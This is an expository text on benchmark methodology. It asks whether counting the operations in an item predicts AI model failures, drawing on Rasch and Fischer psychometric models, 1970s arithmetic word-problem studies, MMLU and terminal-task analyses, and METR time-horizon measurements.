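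An operation count may predict failures on new items and still add nothing to simpler measures. To check, a benchmark builder can first predict failures from features such as word count and the application involved, then add the operation count and see whether the predictions for new items improve. If they don't, extra operations may still cause failures, but the simpler features predict those failures just as well.

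### Giving operations different weights

A count may predict difficulty poorly because it treats all operations as equally hard. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has a way to check that assumption.

The starting point is a model that the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability *θ* and each item a difficulty *b*:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

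A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. The pass rate rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 88% when it is two units above. The units are called logits because ability minus difficulty, *θ* − *b*, is the natural logarithm of the odds of passing.

In 1973, the psychologist Gerhard Fischer proposed the linear logistic test model, which builds each item's difficulty from the operations it requires:

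*b* = *c* + *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*n*ₖ

Here *n*₁ is the number of times the item requires the first type of operation, *w*₁ is the difficulty each one adds, and *c* is a constant. A plain operation count is Fischer's model with equal weights, which simplifies the formula to *b* = *c* + *w* × *n*, where *n* is the total number of operations.

Suppose a builder has measured the difficulty of four Word requests, A to D, that combine text, chart and layout edits. The table shows these measurements, along with predictions for two new requests, E and F. The last column is for an agent with an ability of 0.

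| Request | Text edits | Chart edits | Layout edits | Count | Difficulty | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2.8 | 94% |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −2.4 | 92% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2.2 | 90% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1.2 | 77% |
| E (predicted) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2.2 | 90% |
| F (predicted) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 45% |

B has two more text edits than A and is 0.4 logits harder, so each text edit adds 0.2 logits. Comparing C and D with A gives 0.6 for a chart edit and 1.6 for a layout edit. The constant is −3.0, which is A's difficulty without its one text edit. The model predicts that the agent will pass E, with four text edits, twice as often as F, with two layout edits, whereas a plain count would rank E as the hardest of the six requests.

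C and D show how to test the equal-weight assumption. Both have a count of 2, so with equal weights they should be equally difficult, but D is one logit harder. Chance could produce a gap like this in real data, so the builder can fit the model twice, once with a single shared weight and once with three separate weights, and compare how probable each fit makes the observed passes and failures. If the weights are equal, twice the gain in log-likelihood from using separate weights will exceed 5.99 only about 5% of the time.

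Fischer's model also assumes that two items with the same operations are exactly equally difficult, which is rarely true. Later versions add an error term for other differences in difficulty between items. Without it, a large set of results can make the weights look much more certain than they are.

Estimating the weights also requires a suitable mix of items. If every chart edit in a benchmark comes with a layout edit, more data won't separate their effects. The model also gives each agent a single ability, which implies that all agents find the same items hardest. The *WordEval* results contradict this, because combining layout-coupled edits hurt four agents badly and barely affected the other four.

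The multiplication rule *p*ⁿ also allows different weights, but they add on the scale of the logarithm of the chance of passing. In logits, the effect of an extra operation therefore depends on how many the item already has. When *p* is 99%, going from one operation to two adds about 0.70 logits of difficulty, while going from ten to eleven adds about 0.10. A builder should try both scales before concluding that the weights are unequal, particularly if most items are short and easy.

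### Arithmetic word problems

Education researchers were comparing step counts with error rates before Fischer's model appeared. For *An Analysis of the Structural Variables That Determine Problem-Solving Difficulty* (1970), Loftus gave 100 arithmetic word problems to 16 sixth-grade pupils from two schools in a poor part of California. The pupils worked at a teletype, a typewriter connected to a computer. They chose which numbers to add, subtract, multiply or divide, and the computer did the calculation. They solved 47% of the problems. Loftus and Patrick Suppes appear to have published the same study as a journal article in 1972.

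Loftus counted steps and operations separately. Finding the average of eight numbers takes eight steps (seven additions and one division) but only two different operations. A weighted sum of these two counts and six other features predicted the log-odds of an error on each problem. This is close to Fischer's approach, but it treats the pupils as one group instead of estimating an ability for each.

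The table gives each feature's t-value, which is its estimated weight divided by the standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Feature | t-value |
|---|---|
| Needs different operations from the problem before it | 5.75 |
| Number of different operations | 4.71 |
| Grammatical complexity of the most complex sentence | 3.84 |
| Number of words | 2.85 |
| Requires a conversion of units | 2.25 |
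| Lacks a word that hints at the operation | 1.65 |
| Gives the numbers in an unhelpful order | 1.07 |
| Number of steps | 0.76 |

The eight features together accounted for 70% of the variation in difficulty (R² = 0.70). The number of different operations alone accounted for about 45%. The number of steps, which is closer to what most benchmark builders count, added almost nothing once the other features were in the formula. Loftus found the same pattern in each school separately.

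Steps may still matter. The computer did the arithmetic, so an extra step gave pupils no extra chance to miscalculate. The two counts also overlap, because a problem with three different operations needs at least three steps, so some of the effect attributed to operations may be due to steps.

The formula was badly wrong about some two-step problems. One asked for the length of a fence around a playground 273 feet long and 21 feet wide. The formula predicted that half the pupils would solve it, but only 6% did. Pupils typically multiplied the two numbers, or added them only once. Another problem said that Mary, who is 40, is twice as old as Betty was two years ago, and asked for Betty's age. The formula predicted that 39% would solve it, but nobody did, and pupils tended to start by subtracting two years.

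#### A test on new problems

The 70% figure measures how well the formula fits the problems used to estimate its weights. Searle, Lorton and Suppes tried a similar formula on new problems in *Structural Variables Affecting CAI Performance on Arithmetic Word Problems* (1974). They combined Loftus's data with results from 27 pupils in an advanced mathematics class and used the 65 problems that everyone had completed. Adding the number of steps to a formula with nine other features didn't visibly improve the fit, so they left the number of steps out. Their final formula used five features, including the number of different operations and the number of words, and had an R² of 0.60.

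Searle and colleagues used this formula to arrange 700 new problems from easiest to hardest for a computer-based course. They then analysed 25 introductory problems and the first 100 in the new order. Between 51 and 309 pupils answered each problem. The formula predicted success rates between 79% and 95%, but the actual rates ran from 3% to 94%. Kendall's correlation between the predicted and actual order was −0.086, so the predicted order was no better than a random one.

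This was a severe test because it covered only problems that the formula predicted would be easy. Even a useful formula can rank items poorly within such a narrow range, and this one might have done better across all 700 problems, whose predicted success rates went down to 7%. But the errors were too large for the narrow range to explain them all. Some of the hardest problems were very short, such as "What fraction of # is #?", where each # stands for a number. Searle and colleagues suggest that these were difficult because they were tersely worded and had no story.

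When they re-estimated the five weights from the new results, R² was only 0.44, and the number of words no longer had a significant effect. A formula with 22 features raised R² to 0.81, but they had defined some of those features after looking at the results, and they didn't test the formula on further problems. Within this formula, adding the number of different operations raised R² by 0.21, and adding the number of steps raised it by 0.02. These figures depend on the order in which they added the features, but the number of steps again looks like the weaker predictor.

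### Other reasons long items fail

Longer tasks often have more requirements and more checks, either of which could explain the extra failures. *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines several skills, such as procedures for handling files or data, into one terminal task. Before writing the task, a language model links the skills into a workflow and adds file formats, constraints and conditions for success. The same process therefore makes workflows longer and adds more ways to fail.

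The table compares FACET with five other collections of terminal tasks. The pass rates are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with one attempt per task. A turn is one exchange between an agent and the terminal, so the average number of turns is a rough guide to length but not an operation count.

| Collection | Turns per run | Checks per task | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless-Terminals | 4.5 | 5.5 | 83% |
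| Tmax | 11.1 | 3.3 | 80% |
| TerminalWorld | 11.9 | 4.0 | 57% |
| Terminal-Lego | 5.8 | 16.6 | 47% |
| Nemotron-Terminal | 6.1 | 6.2 | 41% |
| FACET | 11.9 | 22.8 | 27% |

Tmax, TerminalWorld and FACET have runs of similar length, but their pass rates range from 80% to 27%. Across the six collections, the rank correlation with the pass rate is −0.77 for checks and −0.37 for turns. Six collections are too few to establish either relationship, and their tasks differ in many other ways. Still, someone who compared only Endless-Terminals with FACET could attribute the difference in pass rate to length when it may come partly from the checks.

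A builder can add the number of checks to the prediction as a separate feature, but if each new edit brings one new check, controlling for checks also removes much of the real effect of edits. It is better to separate checks that belong to a requested operation from those that apply to the whole item, such as a required file format.

#### Scores near zero or 100%

A count can't predict a model's failures if the model hardly ever fails. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. With a large reasoning budget, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro got all but two right (99.4%), so no feature of the questions could correlate strongly with its errors. GPT-5.1 had the opposite problem when it answered without reasoning, getting only 8.8% right. With reasoning, it got 93.2%.

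A weak correlation in results like these is poor evidence against an operation count. To test the count, the benchmark builder needs models that pass some items and fail others, or longer and shorter versions of the same items.

Guessing puts a different kind of floor under accuracy. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed answers from 1,000 openly available models to the 14,042 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. For the science and mathematics questions, they estimated how quickly each model's accuracy fell as the chain of reasoning words in a question got longer. Stronger models seemed to lose much more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.77 between a model's ability and the slope of its accuracy.

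Most of that pattern came from guessing. A weak model gets about 25% of four-option questions right by chance, so its accuracy has little room to fall. Paquin and Jain simulated answers in which longer chains affected all models equally, and the same analysis gave an even stronger correlation of −0.90. They then built the 25% floor into the model:

chance of a correct answer = 0.25 + 0.75 × chance without guessing

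After the correction, stronger models still lost more, but only slightly. A benchmark builder who tests an operation count on multiple-choice items should make the same correction.

#### Results for other groups

The weights can also change with the people or models in the sample. Loftus found that unit conversion was one of the least useful predictors in the school with the lower average IQ, more useful in the other school, and among the most useful in an earlier study of very able pupils. However, Searle and colleagues found moderate agreement between deaf and hearing pupils in which problems were hardest (Kendall's correlation of 0.51).

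Language models with similar scores can fail different questions. Park, Kim and Kim report pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy in which one mostly failed questions that people also found hard, while the other failed many that people found easy. A correlation between the count and difficulty averaged over such models may describe neither of them. Builders should calculate the correlation for each model and repeat the test when they add new models.

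### Other ways to predict difficulty

#### Features of the text

Language software can count the operation words in a question, which takes even less work than having a person count operations. Paquin and Jain did this for MMLU, but the count had a correlation of 0.985 with question length, so it was almost the same measure. The longest chain of linked operation words, with harder words given more weight, was less closely correlated with question length, at 0.58.

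They used these two measures and seven others, such as grammatical complexity and rare words, to predict the difficulty of held-out questions.

| Predictor | Variation in difficulty explained |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.6% |
| Nine features of the question's text | 3.3% |
| Features of the answer options | 6.8% |
| Subject | 13.5% |

A question's subject alone, such as law or physics, was about four times as informative about its difficulty as all nine features of its text together. Even a neural network that read the question and its answer options explained only 12.7% of the variation in difficulty.

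MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a word in a question isn't the same as an edit or tool call that an agent must make, so the results are weak evidence about counts taken from a reference solution. They are better evidence against automatic difficulty labels based on an instruction's wording, unless the builder has shown that the labels predict difficulty better than word count and subject do.

#### Human error rates

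Human error rates, like operation counts, can be available before anyone tests a model. The South Korean exam provides unusually good data on them, based on hundreds of thousands of students a year. Its examiners also assign each question a point value, which was 3 or 4 for the questions Park, Kim and Kim used.

They compared how well the two measures predicted the average accuracy of models on each question.

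| Condition | R² from human error rates | R² from examiners' points |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no reasoning | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Extended reasoning | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Human error rates predicted better in both conditions, and they added information to a prediction that already included the points. The comparison somewhat favours them, because the points take only two values and can't distinguish between questions with the same value. But most difficulty tiers have the same limitation, since they reduce a range of counts to three or four labels.

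Even the human error rates left most of the variation in model accuracy unexplained, though they better predicted how much the models wrote. With extended reasoning, the models produced about 102 more tokens for each percentage-point increase in the human error rate (correlation 0.59). A model may therefore write more on a question that people find hard without being much more likely to get it wrong.

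#### Demand profiles

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes each task by the abilities and knowledge it demands. Its system, ADeLe, has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, social understanding and several fields of knowledge. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". A language model followed written rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks.

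They illustrate the idea with four scales. If a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. Its high ability on the third scale doesn't make up for this. An operation count adds everything into one total, which can't show whether any single demand exceeds the model's ability.

ADeLe has a separate scale for the size of a task, called Volume. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues explain it with an exercise of ten simple additions, all of which must be correct to pass. This is much harder to pass than a single addition but requires no more mathematical ability. Adding operations of the same kind to an item mainly raises its Volume, while adding a new kind of operation may also raise other demands.

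To predict results, they trained a separate program on these ratings and on the past successes and failures of each of 15 models. It predicted success on individual items better than programs that worked directly from the text, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. The word-problem formula failed this kind of test. However, the program needs 18 ratings for every item and a large set of results for every model, whereas an operation count needs neither.

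#### Human completion time

Human completion time can be seen as a count of operations weighted by how long each one takes, so an operation that takes an expert an hour to work out adds far more than a click. METR uses human completion time to measure a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds on half of its attempts. Ord's half-life model is also based on this time.

Measuring time becomes difficult when models can do very long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people 8 hours or less. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, gives two reasons for the uncertainty. First, the benchmark had few very long tasks,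 and the model was close to passing everything in it. Second, people's times on the long tasks were more often guesses than measurements, so the predictor was less accurate for those tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks. The estimates changed somewhat but generally stayed within the earlier confidence intervals.

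In November 2026, METR published another update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

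Like an operation count, the time an expert needs doesn't distinguish between kinds of task. A coding task and a research-design task could take an expert equally long, yet a model might do well on the first and badly on the second. Reporting the kind of task alongside the time would help, but adding more hours to the scale won't.

The figures for these predictors can't be ranked together. Loftus's 70% comes from fitting eight features to the same 100 problems they were meant to explain, while the 3.3% for MMLU comes from held-out questions in 57 subjects. To find out whether human time or an operation count predicts difficulty better, a benchmark builder has to compare them on the same items, with the same models and scoring rule.

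### What to report beside the count

A builder who has tested an operation count should publish:

- each model's pass rate at each count, with the number of items and a confidence interval
- the rank correlation between the count and the failure rate, separately for each model
- the number of items that every model passed and the number that every model failed
- how well the count predicts failures on held-back items, compared with word count alone and with the number of checks alone
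- separate weights for the main types of operation, and whether they fit better than equal weights
- the models' versions and settings, the tools they had, the scoring rule and the date of the test

A small benchmark won't support all of this. *WordEval*, for example, has 96 compositional items, far too few to estimate a weight for every Word command. The builder could instead group the commands into a few broad types, choosing the groups before looking at the results.

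The most useful thing to publish is a file with one row per attempt, giving the item, model, result, number of operations of each type, number of checks and instruction length. Other researchers could then try different weights or cut-offs, and add new models without recounting the operations.
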